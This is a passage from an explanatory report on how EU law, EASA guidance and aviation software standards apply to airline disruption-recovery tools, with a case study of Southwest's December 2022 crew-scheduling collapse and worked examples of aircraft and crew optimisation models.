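The European rules on airline operations are in Regulation (EU) No 965/2012. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts changes to it and publishes *acceptable means of compliance*, which are non-binding descriptions of one way to meet a rule. National authorities supervise most airlines.

Paragraph ORO.GEN.110 of the regulation requires the operator to have a system for exercising operational control over its flights. EU law does not give dispatchers the joint responsibility that US law does, so a European airline cannot assume that a second licensed person has to agree before departure. An airline that wants that safeguard has to write it into its own operations manual.

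ORO.GEN.200, the counterpart of Part 5, requires the operator to identify the safety hazards of its activities, evaluate them, manage the risks and verify that its measures work. The specific duty to manage change comes from EASA's acceptable means of compliance, which describe a documented process for identifying internal and external changes that could harm safety. An operator may use another method if it can show that the method meets the regulation. In practice the result is close to the US one, because an airline can hardly identify the hazards of its activities without considering the software that assigns its crews.

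ORO.GEN.205 covers bought-in tools more directly than anything in US law. It requires an operator that buys products or services as part of its activities to ensure that they comply with the applicable requirements and that its management system considers the hazards that come with them. A vendor's assurance that the tool is safe doesn't meet this requirement by itself.

The operator needs its authority's prior approval only for changes defined in ORO.GEN.130, including changes to the scope of its certificate and to the lines of responsibility in its management system. Installing a solver at the existing crew desk would not normally need approval, but moving the desk to an outside contractor might.

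Regulation (EU) 2023/203, which has applied since 22 February 2026, also requires airlines to manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety. Their risk assessments should cover any recovery tool that can write to crew records, because an intruder could use it to make an unavailable pilot appear available.

### EASA's levels and its proposed requirements

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people. A Level 0 system processes information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information or make a decision. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* divides the levels further. The most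 useful distinction here is between Level 3A, where a person can override the system, and Level 3B, where nobody can.

A recovery tool that only informs or recommends fits Level 1. One that acts after approval is close to the boundary between Levels 1 and 2, because a person decides and the software carries out the decision. A tool that acts alone is at Level 2 if somebody supervises it as it works, and probably at Level 3 if staff are only notified afterwards. An airline should classify each function separately, because the same product might rank aircraft swaps at Level 1 and rebook passengers at Level 3.

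The label should describe what staff can do in the time they have for each change. EASA warns in its paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI requirements in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They would set general standards for the assurance, human factors and ethics of Level 1 and 2 AI, but airlines do not currently have to comply with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

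The NPA is likely to extend to airline operations eventually. EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act that could later cover further areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, lists Regulation 965/2012 among the rules to be amended and aircraft operators among those affected. It does not commit EASA to setting specific requirements for crew scheduling or recovery tools.

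The proposal is still a useful guide to what a regulator may ask for. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define the conditions each system is meant to work in and ensure that its training and test data represent those conditions. They would also have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Systems could not learn during operations. Developers would train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process.

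For a delay predictor, this would mean that an airline that trained the model on three mild winters couldn't rely on it in an ice storm without evidence that it works in those conditions. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA sets objectives for developers but gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into assurance requirements for the learned component. For example, an airline can state that a predictor is valid for up to 200 cancellations a day, but no guidance specifies how many such days the training data should contain.

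Some recovery tools may fall outside the proposal. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a site about drone rules, the NPA excludes "hybrid AI" (systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning) when it has a high safety impact. It also excludes AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check. A product that feeds learned predictions into a solver could count as hybrid. The duties in Regulation 965/2012 would still apply to an excluded tool, so exclusion would not amount to permission to use it. It would mean that EASA had not yet worked out what evidence to ask for.

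EASA's non-binding guidance may also come to cover ordinary solvers that would not have been called AI five years ago. Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper, published in 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds Level 3 and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Consultation on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026.

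The September paper covers when an organisation should have to *qualify* a tool, which means producing evidence that its output can be relied on. EASA's position is that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The rule-based checker in the Denver example would not count as independent, so on EASA's principle the airline would have to add a check that uses a separate source or produce much stronger evidence about the tool and its data.

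The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's Level 2 allows some of that authority under oversight. The association also warned that AI systems may offer made-up solutions without telling the user. This describes a silent wrong answer, although the association was speaking about AI in aviation generally and gave no example from an operations control centre. Banning software decisions would not remove this hazard, because a controller could still accept a made-up plan.

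### Whether the AI Act treats crew assignment as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. A crew-assignment tool could fall into that class through aviation law or through the Act's category for managing workers.

The aviation route to high-risk status probably does not apply. The Act lists product-safety laws whose products can contain high-risk AI, but its aviation entry concerns the design, production and sale of aircraft, and the wording refers to unmanned aircraft. Software at a crew desk is not part of an aircraft. Article 108 also requires EU lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write certain aviation rules, but those rules cover airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft, not airline operations. If EASA extends its requirements to operations, it will go beyond what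 Article 108 requires. The Act's separate category for critical infrastructure mentions road traffic but not airlines.

The worker-management route is much more likely to matter, and it applies to airlines as to any employer. Annex III of the Act covers AI systems intended to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour.

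Whether a tool meets that description depends on what it uses to choose people. A solver might staff the 17:00 from Denver with the cheapest crew that is nearby, qualified and within its legal hours. A vendor could argue that these criteria are facts about the job and the law, not personal traits. A union could answer that a qualification is a personal characteristic. Both readings are possible, though the vendor's seems closer to the purpose of the category. If the tool also predicts which reserve pilots are likely to call in sick or answer the phone slowly, and ranks them accordingly, it is allocating work based on individual behaviour, and the airline should treat it as high-risk.

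The Act has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A vendor might claim it for a tool that only makes recommendations. However, the exception never covers a system that profiles people, and EU data-protection law defines profiling to include predicting a person's reliability or behaviour. The reserve-pilot predictor would therefore not qualify, even if a scheduler made every final choice.

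Some solvers may not be AI systems under the Act. The definition depends on whether software infers how to produce its output, and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 also exclude some traditional optimisation methods, but they are not binding. A product that adds a language model or a learned predictor to its solver loses most of the benefit of these exclusions. An airline should ask the vendor for a written classification of each component, with reasons.

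None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Council of the EU gave the original starting dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and set new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for the worker-management category and the second is for AI in regulated products.

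From December 2027, the vendor of a high-risk crew tool will have to manage the tool's risks, govern its training data, document it, build in record-keeping and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Vendors of worker-management systems assess their own compliance, so even a high-risk classification will not require outside approval. As the user, the airline will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, ensure that input data under its control are relevant, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system. The airline can't transfer its duty on input data to the vendor by contract, because it owns the crew records.

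### Engineering standards an airline could borrow

Aviation has detailed standards for software and data, and vendors sometimes cite them. An airline should know what each standard covers before accepting a citation as evidence.

RTCA, a US body that develops technical standards for aviation, publishes DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft. The standard has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and Level D software 26. A safety assessment of the aircraft determines the level, and that assessment does not cover a program at a crew desk.

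If an airline applied the standard anyway, the most useful part would be traceability. Every requirement must be linked to code and a test, and every piece of code to a requirement. In a solver, the Brazilian airline control centre's 12-hour rest rule would have a numbered requirement, a constraint that implements it, and tests at 11 hours 59 minutes and 12 hours. When the rule changed, staff could find everything that depended on it. They could also find constraints that nobody could explain, such as a temporary exception that someone had added years earlier and never removed.

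DO-278A applies similar methods to ground systems for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management. It is more relevant to recovery tools because it covers commercial off-the-shelf software, where a buyer may be unable to see the code or development records. The buyer then has to make up for the missing evidence, for example with additional tests or the product's service history. Airlines buying recovery tools have the same problem. But DO-278A addresses systems that support air traffic services, and an airline's solver does not separate or guide aircraft.

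DO-200B covers the processing of aeronautical data, such as the navigation databases that airlines load into aircraft. It requires each organisation in the chain to define and protect qualities including accuracy, completeness, timeliness and traceability to the source. It does not cover crew records, but the same qualities matter for them. In the Denver example, traceability would have shown that the entry "arrives 15:40" came from a schedule and not from anyone who had seen the crew arrive.

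The fourth standard covers machine learning in safety-related products for aircraft and air traffic management. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. The work has focused on models that finish learning before they enter service. The standard would require developers of a delay predictor to define the conditions in which the model should work, show that the data cover those conditions, and verify that the installed model behaves like the one they trained. Before citing the standard in a contract, an airline should confirm which edition SAE and EUROCAE have issued and what it covers, because a draft gives a vendor no definite requirements to meet.

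All four standards support an approval process in which an applicant shows evidence to an authority. Ground tools bought from a vendor usually don't go through such a process, so nobody checks the vendor's claim to have followed a standard unless the airline does. The airline could still write selected parts of the standards into the contract. Full compliance with DO-178C would be expensive and would mostly address coding errors, which may not be the main source of wrong plans. Requiring traceable rules and a named source for each data field would cost much less and directly address the errors described so far.

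### Requirements an airline can write down

The table turns these sources into requirements for a purchase contract or a safety case. "Binding" means the cited duty is law in the place named, but the wording in the second column is usually only one way to meet it. "Guidance" covers both published guidance and proposals that are not yet in force. "Analogy" marks a standard written for another kind of system.

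| Requirement | What to ask for | Source and status |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating limits | A list of the fleets, bases, rule sets and disruption sizes for which the output is valid, and what the tool does outside them | Part 5 system analysis: binding in the US. NPA 2025-07: guidance |
| Data quality | An owner, an original source and a maximum age for every field the tool relies on | DO-200B: analogy. AI Act duty on input data: binding from 2 December 2027 if the tool is high-risk under the worker-management category |
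| Traceable rules | A link from each constraint to the regulation, manual or labour agreement behind it, and to a test | DO-178C: analogy |
| Independent checks | For each safety-related output, a check that uses a different source of facts, or evidence that justifies relying on the tool without one | EASA's September 2026 paper: guidance. DO-278A for evidence about off-the-shelf software: analogy |
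| Human authority | A named role that decides each type of change, with time and information to refuse it | Captain's and dispatcher's signatures on the release of scheduled flights: binding in the US. Operator's system of operational control: binding in the EU. Authority over other recovery decisions: guidance from EASA |
| Logging | The inputs, software version, options shown, choice made and person who made it | Records of hazard analyses and safety management: binding in the US and EU. Detailed logs of each recommendation: guidance from NPA 2025-07, and binding under the AI Act from 2 December 2027 for high-risk worker-management tools |
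| Change control | Advance notice of every change to rules, models or data connections, with a new hazard analysis and a way to restore the previous version | Part 5: binding in the US. Hazard management under ORO.GEN.200 and ORO.GEN.205: binding in the EU. EASA's documented change process: guidance |

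## Keeping crew and aircraft records accurate

A purchase contract can require an owner, an original source and a maximum age for every field a recovery tool uses, but the airline still has to keep those fields accurate on a day when hundreds of flights change at short notice. Crew records are the hardest to keep accurate because crew movements aren't reported automatically, as aircraft movements are.

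### What the tool reads

A solver that repairs a schedule needs at least five kinds of record. Systems differ between airlines, but the table gives a typical arrangement and the effect of a cancellation shortly before departure.

| Record | What usually updates it | How a late cancellation makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crew position | The schedule, until a check-in, a phone call or a scheduler corrects it | The crew appears at the destination of a flight that never left |
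| Duty start | The crew member's check-in | A new assignment overwrites the time the crew actually reported |
| Qualifications | The training department, plus a count of recent flights | A pilot misses the flight that would have kept her recent practice current, but the count includes it |
| Aircraft position | Automatic messages when the aircraft leaves the gate, takes off, lands and parks | The present position is right, but tonight's position depends on a flight that will not operate |
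| Open defects | Entries by pilots and technicians in the maintenance log | The aircraft never reaches the base where technicians were going to repair it tonight |

Most of these records mix observations with forecasts. A landing message is an observation, but the entry that listed two pilots in Denver at 15:40 was a forecast. Somebody made it when building the roster, and it stayed there until somebody replaced it. On an ordinary day nearly all the forecasts come true, so the difference hardly matters.

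If an airline cancels tomorrow's flight this evening, a scheduler can rebuild the rest of the pairing while the crew is still at home or in a hotel, but if it cancels forty minutes before departure, the crew has already reported. Suppose the pilots checked in at 06:00 and the scheduler moves them to a flight with a 13:00 report time. If the new time replaces the old one, the tool treats the pilots as starting their day at 13:00, when they are already seven hours into it.

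### Southwest in December 2022

Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews nationwide during Winter Storm Elliott. Its chief operating officer told a Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023) that the airline had cancelled some flights in advance, as it usually does for a large storm, but that the cold, wind and frozen precipitation were worse than forecast. Southwest then cancelled almost all flights at Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of the 23rd, and at Chicago Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. Denver and Midway were its two largest stations and two of its eleven crew bases, and 25% of its flight crews started and finished their work at these two.

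Southwest's crews generally work three-day pairings, so when a crew could not leave Denver on Thursday, its Friday and Saturday flights in other cities also had no crew. Schedulers reassigned crews where they could and called in reserves from other bases. As the storm moved east, communication between the control centre, the airports and crew scheduling got worse. The airline began cancelling flights one by one close to departure, instead of in batches well ahead as it normally would.

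Two separate programs handled these changes. Murray, the pilots' union president, describes the first, "Baker", as an in-house program that optimises changes to aircraft and passenger routings and takes little account of crews. Crew schedulers used the second, a GE Aerospace product that employees called SkySolver, which produces separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants. Baker could therefore propose a plan for flights that had no available crew, and the union says it did so on 23 December.

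SkySolver had a different limit. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, explained in Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here* that the tool could find crews for future flights but could not clear up past changes that staff had not yet resolved. Watterson testified that schedulers could not keep up with the volume of changes, so they did not update individual assignments in time, and the tool could not reassign anyone without those updates. A solver needs a starting point for every crew, but Press Herald's *As Southwest Airlines recovers from one meltdown, how does it prevent another?* (2023) reports that thousands of pilots and flight attendants were out of place and unaccounted for.

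Jordan said in Union Leader's *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan talks about the holiday meltdown* that Southwest's cancellation rate roughly matched the industry's until about 24 December. Many crews began that day out of position or on required rest, according to Fortune (2022), and by Christmas Day hundreds of flights were waiting for crews although the weather was improving. Jordan said the airline had a good plan on both nights for recovering the next day, but on the morning of the 26th staff found they could not clear the past problems and the network was in worse shape than they had expected. Watterson, quoted by Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2022), said that for several days staff had come close to solving the problem "and then it had to be reset". Southwest cancelled nearly 3,000 flights that Monday, about 71% of its schedule.

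That day the airline decided to cut its schedule by about two-thirds from 27 to 29 December. Its final summary and action plan gives the reduced level as about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000 (Southwest Airlines, 2023). Southwest quickly trained more than 100 employees from other departments to correct past assignments by hand, so that the crew tool had usable data again. It also flew empty aircraft to where it needed them, 517 times by the union's count. The full schedule resumed on 30 December. By then Southwest had cancelled about 16,700 flights, though the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives the total as 16,900.

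Several other figures come only from the union. Murray says that between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots deadheaded (travelled as passengers) on each day of the disruption, and estimates that more than 1,000 pilots had a duty day of over 15 hours. He reproduces one pilot's roster, which shows five days of nothing but deadheading and ends in Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from the pilot's base.

Murray also criticises the reset. He says that Southwest cancelled any flight it considered to have no crew, but that very few of the cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer. If he is right, Southwest may have cancelled flights that it had the crews to fly. Alternatively, many of the assignments may have existed only in the records, while the pilots were somewhere else. It is unclear from his testimony which was more common, and the airline may not have known on 26 December either.

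### The company's explanation and the union's

Watterson told the committee that the root cause was a lack of winter resilience. Southwest had too little deicing equipment at key airports, and the extreme cold affected jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. FlightGlobal reports that he called the crew scheduling system "the last domino to fall". He said the crew software never stopped working, but the number of late changes overwhelmed the people and processes around it.

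The union put more weight on old technology and processes. It agreed that Southwest had prepared badly for the storm, but it also blamed the airline's failure to modernise crew management and leaders who ignored warnings the union says it had given since 2014. Its main precedent is October 2021, when storms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations because, in the union's view, the airline could not manage its crew network. The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023) lends this some support by quoting a message sent to employees during the disruption, in which the vice president of crew scheduling wrote that the company had long known about the limits of its tools.

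Both sides had a stake in the matter. Cranky Flier discounts union statements somewhat because they usually have a negotiating motive. It also notes that Watterson had worked for a dozen years at Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that Southwest hired to review the event.

The company's and the union's accounts overlap more than the argument at the hearing suggested. The company's final summary lists slow manual processes among its root causes, alongside winter equipment and poor communication between teams. The weather explains why the disruption began at Denver and Midway, but it does much less to explain Christmas Day and the 26th, when conditions were improving and competitors were restoring their schedules. The union therefore has the better case on why the disruption lasted so long. It does not mainly blame the solver, though. Murray says other airlines used the same GE product through the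 same storm without trouble, although he names none. If that is true, the important difference was how Southwest used the tool and what data the tool received.

Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, used a statistical model fitted to public arrival and departure times to infer how many aircraft started each day at Southwest's ten busiest airports. They found nothing unusual on the first day of the disruption, but inferred a growing shortage of aircraft at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the next three. Although Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, nearly half the aircraft bound for them pass through Denver or Midway first.

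The disruption could plausibly have spread this way, which suggests that aircraft positions could give early warning. But the model had only a few days of failure data and inferred aircraft reserves, travel times and airport delays, so it cannot show how much of the trouble came from crews. Watterson said at the time that aircraft were available but the technology could not match crews to them. Both accounts could be true if Southwest had enough aircraft overall but too few in those three cities.

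### The visible failure and the silent one

Most of what went wrong at Southwest was visible. Flights had no crews, the tool could not supply them, and the schedulers were so far behind that, according to Murray, they told dispatchers they could take no more inquiries. The failure was extremely costly, but nobody in the control centre could have believed the tool was working normally.

The silent error was in the crew lists, which Murray says pilots reported to be inaccurate. Press reports are consistent with this. In a Wall Street Journal account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, union leaders said the airline was scrambling to work out where its crews were. A CNN report carried by KION describes schedulers checking by hand which pilots and flight attendants were still within federal limits on working hours.

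Long telephone waits made Southwest's crew records less accurate. The airline's scheduling system relied on crew members' own reports of their location, according to IBJ, and crews posted screenshots showing hold times of eight hours or more. A flight attendant on hold that long might be trying to correct a record that had been wrong since the morning. The schedulers who could have answered were busy locating other people, so the records became outdated fastest when the airline most needed them.

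Neither the company nor the union has published a count of the wrong entries, so the number of cancellations they caused is unknown. Neither account describes the clearest example of the hazard, in which a solver computes a complete plan from false positions and controllers carry it out. The plans of 24 and 25 December come closest, since managers thought them good in the evening but found the next day that the network had not recovered. Jordan attributed the second failure to the uncleared backlog and did not say whether software or staff had drawn up the plans.

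### What a 2% error rate does to a plan

Even a small share of wrong records can spoil a large plan. Suppose that 2% of crew records are wrong and that each error is independent of the others. A plan that uses one crew has a 98% chance of relying on a true record, and a plan that uses two has a chance of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. With 100 crews, the chance that every record is true is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

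or about 13%. The other 87% of such plans contain at least one crew that is not where, or not what, the record shows. The 2% is only an illustration, since no airline discussed here has published its rate.

For 90% of its 100-crew plans to be free of errors, an airline would need to cut its error rate to about one record in a thousand. That is hard to achieve when tired people enter the data by hand during a snowstorm. Expecting a few errors and keeping reserve crews to cover them is more realistic, but the number of reserves needed depends on whether the errors occur singly or together.

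In practice, errors in crew records tend to occur together. One cancelled flight can make the records of every crew member assigned to it wrong, and one closed airport can do the same for dozens of crews. A simple model divides 100 crews into ten groups of ten, such as crews due through the same airport in the same hour. Each group has a 2% chance that all its records are wrong, and otherwise they are all correct.

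| | Independent errors | Errors in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong records | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the plan has no errors | 13% | 82% |
| Chance of more than five errors | 1.5% | 18% |

When errors cluster, a plan is much more likely to contain none, but flights are also much more likely to be left without crews. An airline with five reserve crews could cover the independent errors in more than 98% of plans, while clustered errors would exhaust those reserves nearly one time in five. Anyone who tests a tool by counting the plans that contain an error would therefore prefer the clustered case.

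An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate on a single day. If 1% of records are wrong on 29 days of a month and 31% on the day of a storm, the monthly average is still 2%, but a 100-crew plan on the storm day would contain about 31 wrong records. Southwest was exposed to this risk because a quarter of its crews belonged to two bases that the storm shut at almost the same time. An airline should measure its error rate during disruptions, and separately for each base.

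Clustered errors are at least easier to find. In the grouped model, a scheduler could find every error by calling one crew in each of the ten groups, but if errors were independent, the scheduler would have to call all 100 crews to be sure. So when one crew is found to be in the wrong place, the scheduler should next call the other crews from the same flight or airport.

### Keeping false records out of the plan

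Southwest's own remedies dealt mostly with the backlog. GE supplied an upgrade that would let the crew tool work through broken pairings, and Watterson told the hearing that the upgrade would go live the next day, according to Cantwell's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). The airline kept its newly trained schedulers as a surge team and added measures such as the number of open crew assignments to its warning dashboard. By December 2025 it had spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including a new movement control system and optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025).

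The order credits this investment with moving Southwest from eighth to third among ten large US airlines for the share of flights completed. That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because it compares all of 2022, including the December collapse, with the first nine months of 2025. The ranking also doesn't measure whether crew records are accurate. A faster solver can clear a backlog of known changes, but it will still use a false position if nobody has flagged it. The steps below target false records, and only one of them, electronic confirmation by crews, appears in Southwest's published action plan.

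Each record should include the time a person or sensor last observed the fact and the source of that observation. The time a computer last saved the entry is a poor substitute, because a system can rewrite a forecast every minute without anyone having seen the crew. When a flight is cancelled, the system should also withdraw every forecast that depended on it, including the crew's later legs, the aircraft's overnight position and any repair planned there. Relying only on a maximum age to remove outdated records is too slow, because a record can become false a minute after somebody confirms it.

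The airline can then ask the crews. If confirming each crew takes a three-minute phone call, 25 schedulers would need two hours to confirm 1,000 crews. An app can ask everyone at once. It should ask where the crew member is, when they reported for duty and, if they have finished for the day, whether they have a hotel room. It's best to ask about the hotel room at the end of the duty, so that the app doesn't wake someone during their rest.

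The technology for crew acknowledgements may be easier to arrange than the labour agreement. Southwest already sent crews automatic notices, but Jordan told Cranky Flier that he believed requiring an acknowledgement would take a contract change. A spokesperson added that the airline could change the scheduling rules in its union agreements only by negotiation. The company's action plan nevertheless included better electronic notification and acknowledgement, along with an upgraded crew phone system. Other airlines would benefit from agreeing with their unions, before a storm, on how quickly crews must answer and what happens if they don't. They also need a phone line that stays free for crew members whose app has failed.

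Crew members can make mistakes too, so their answers need to be checked against other sources, such as aircraft movement messages, boarding scans for deadheading crews and hotel check-ins. Many of these checks are simple. For example, two pilots cannot be in Denver if the aircraft that was to bring them is still parked in Chicago and no boarding scan places them on another flight. Some tools can already read much of this data, including GE's recovery solver, according to CAPA. But they may not compare the sources, so buyers should ask which source the vendor's software uses when the sources conflict.

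The comparison should exclude any source that merely copies the flight schedule. Where two sources conflict, the software should usually take the more recent direct observation, and a crew member's "I'm still in Chicago" should outweigh any number of systems repeating the roster. If the conflict remains, the software should not pick a value just to fill the field.

Accurate records require a database that can hold the value "unknown". Many scheduling screens have no obvious place for it, and blank fields tend to be filled with a default, usually the scheduled value. A clearer design labels each position as confirmed, expected or unknown. A crew in flight might be "expected" at its destination and become "confirmed" on arrival. If the flight diverts, the label should change to "unknown" until somebody reports where the crew will spend the night. Duty start times, qualifications and defects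 need the same labels, although the training or maintenance department would have to supply the confirmation.

Finally, the solver should leave unconfirmed crews out of the plan. Suppose 20 of the 100 crews have no confirmed position, and checking has cut the error rate among the other 80 to one in a thousand. The chance of a plan without errors rises from 13% to about 92%, but 20 flights appear on the controller's screen without a crew. Schedulers can call the 20 missing crews, starting with those whose flights leave soonest, and run the solver again as they answer.

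A strict rule can lead to many cancellations when most crews are unconfirmed. At Southwest on 24 December, it might have excluded so many people that the solver would have cancelled much of the next day's schedule. Southwest eventually cut its schedule by two-thirds anyway, and an early plan showing many flights without crews might have led managers to do so sooner. This is speculation, since nobody has published a test of the rule on Southwest's records. For smaller disruptions, an airline could let the solver provisionally assign an unconfirmed crew if the airline holds a reserve crew for the same flight and sets a deadline for confirmation.

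## Computing a recovery plan

Once the airline has made its records as accurate as it can, a solver turns them into a recovery plan. The solver's builders give it a list of possible decisions, a set of constraints and a cost for each outcome. A mistake in any of these can produce a bad plan even when the records are perfect.

Suppose an airline in Denver has three flights to operate with two aircraft of the same type. Flight 1 leaves for Salt Lake City at 16:00, and Flight 2 brings the same aircraft back by 19:40. Flight 3 leaves for Albuquerque, also at 16:00. The schedule puts Aircraft A on Flights 1 and 2 and Aircraft B on Flight 3, but A will not be ready until 16:40. Each minute of delay costs 0.5 units on Flights 1 and 2, and 1.5 units on Flight 3, which carries many connecting passengers. Cancelling any flight costs 170 units.

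### The aircraft model

Many aircraft solvers use a *time-space network*. Each *node* is an airport at a particular time, such as Denver at 16:40. Each *arc* runs from one node to a later one and represents something an aircraft could do between those times. A ground arc keeps the aircraft where it is, and a flight arc takes it to another airport. A flight arc usually includes the minimum turnaround. Flight 1 lands at 17:30, but its arc ends at 18:10, when the aircraft can leave again.

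To allow for delays, the network contains a copy of each flight for every departure time the solver may choose. *A Benders and column generation method to the integrated airline schedule* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) spaces the copies evenly up to a maximum delay. In the Denver case, Flight 1 needs only a 16:00 copy, which costs nothing, and a 16:40 copy, which costs 20.

The model then needs four symbols:

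- x(a) is the number of aircraft that use arc a, which is 0 or 1 for a flight arc.
- c(a) is the cost of using arc a once.
- z(f) is 1 if the airline cancels flight f and 0 if it doesn't.
- k(f) is the cost of cancelling flight f.

The solver looks for the values of x and z that

minimise Σ c(a) · x(a) + Σ k(f) · z(f)

Each flight must either leave once or be cancelled, so for every flight f,

(sum of x(a) over the copies of f) + z(f) = 1

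Aircraft also can't appear or vanish along the way. This is *flow balance*, and for every node n it requires

sum of x(a) over arcs entering n = sum of x(a) over arcs leaving n

Each aircraft enters the network as one unit of flow, at the place and time it becomes available, and leaves at an airport where the airline needs an aircraft at the end of the recovery period. Flow balance prevents the solver from using an aircraft in Salt Lake City unless one has flown there. But the starting points come from the airline's records, so if a recorded position is wrong, the network still balances even though the aircraft starts in the wrong city.

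When aircraft differ, for example because one is due for an inspection, the model needs a separate x for each aircraft. Jiang and colleagues treat planned maintenance as a special flight that a particular aircraft has to operate, and so does *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (2026). AIRS.ACR, the research solver in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, can skip maintenance at a high penalty, because making it mandatory could leave no feasible plan on a badly disrupted day.

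In the Denver case, the solver has two sensible options. It can keep Aircraft A on Flights 1 and 2, which then both leave 40 minutes late at a cost of 20 each. Or it can swap the aircraft, so that Flights 1 and 2 run on time and Flight 3 leaves 40 minutes late at a cost of 60. It picks the first plan, with a total cost of 40.

### The crew model

Crew solvers often use a *set-covering model*. Another program first lists candidate pairings for each crew, all of which it considers legal, and the solver then picks a combination that covers the flights as cheaply as possible. The symbols are:

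- y(p) is 1 if the solver picks pairing p and 0 if it doesn't.
- d(p) is the cost of pairing p.
- q(f,p) is 1 if pairing p includes flight f and 0 if it doesn't.
- u(f) is 1 if flight f ends up without a crew and 0 if it has one.
- m(f) is the cost of leaving flight f uncovered.

The solver has to

minimise Σ d(p) · y(p) + Σ m(f) · u(f)

so that, for every flight f,

(sum of q(f,p) · y(p) over all pairings) + u(f) ≥ 1

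and no crew receives more than one pairing. The "≥" allows two crews on the same flight, in which case one of them deadheads. The u(f) term means the solver can always return an answer, even when there are not enough crews, and the price m(f) determines how hard it tries to avoid uncovered flights.

None of these equations includes rest or duty hours. Those rules are in the program that generates the list of candidate pairings. If that program lacks a rule, illegal pairings enter the list and the solver treats them like any others.

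### Solving in sequence or together

Suppose Denver has two crews for the three flights, both of which must finish by 20:00, and no reserves. Under the aircraft plan, Flight 2 lands at 20:20, so the list of candidates contains no pairing with both Flight 1 and Flight 2. The crew solver puts one crew on Flight 1 and the other on Flight 3, and leaves Flight 2 uncovered. Swapping the two crews makes no difference. The airline pays 20 for the late Flight 1 and 170 to cancel Flight 2.

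| | Aircraft plan as predicted | The same plan after the crew step | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 40 minutes late: 20 | 40 minutes late: 20 | On time: 0 |
| Flight 2 | 40 minutes late: 20 | Cancelled: 170 | On time: 0 |
| Flight 3 | On time: 0 | On time: 0 | 40 minutes late: 60 |
| Total cost | 40 | 190 | 60 |

A joint model would have chosen the swap costing 60, because it excludes the plan costing 40 from the start. AIRS.ACR models aircraft and crews jointly by building a network for each and using the same variable for a flight in both. A flight can therefore operate only if both an aircraft and a crew reach it.

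Solving in sequence doesn't have to result in 190. If the crew desk reports the problem before 16:00, controllers can still make the swap. After that, Aircraft B has left for Albuquerque and the swap is no longer possible. The desks at the Brazilian airline avoided some of these problems by revising one another's answers. Southwest had separate programs for aircraft and crew, and the people left to revise their answers had no time to do it.

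Joint models have a different weakness. They grow quickly, so their builders leave out parts of the problem to keep them solvable. AIRS.ACR leaves passengers to a second program. Neither the model by Jiang and colleagues nor the one in *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* includes crews, though both are "integrated" in that they plan several other things together. A buyer should ask what a vendor's integrated plan includes.

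### How solvers search

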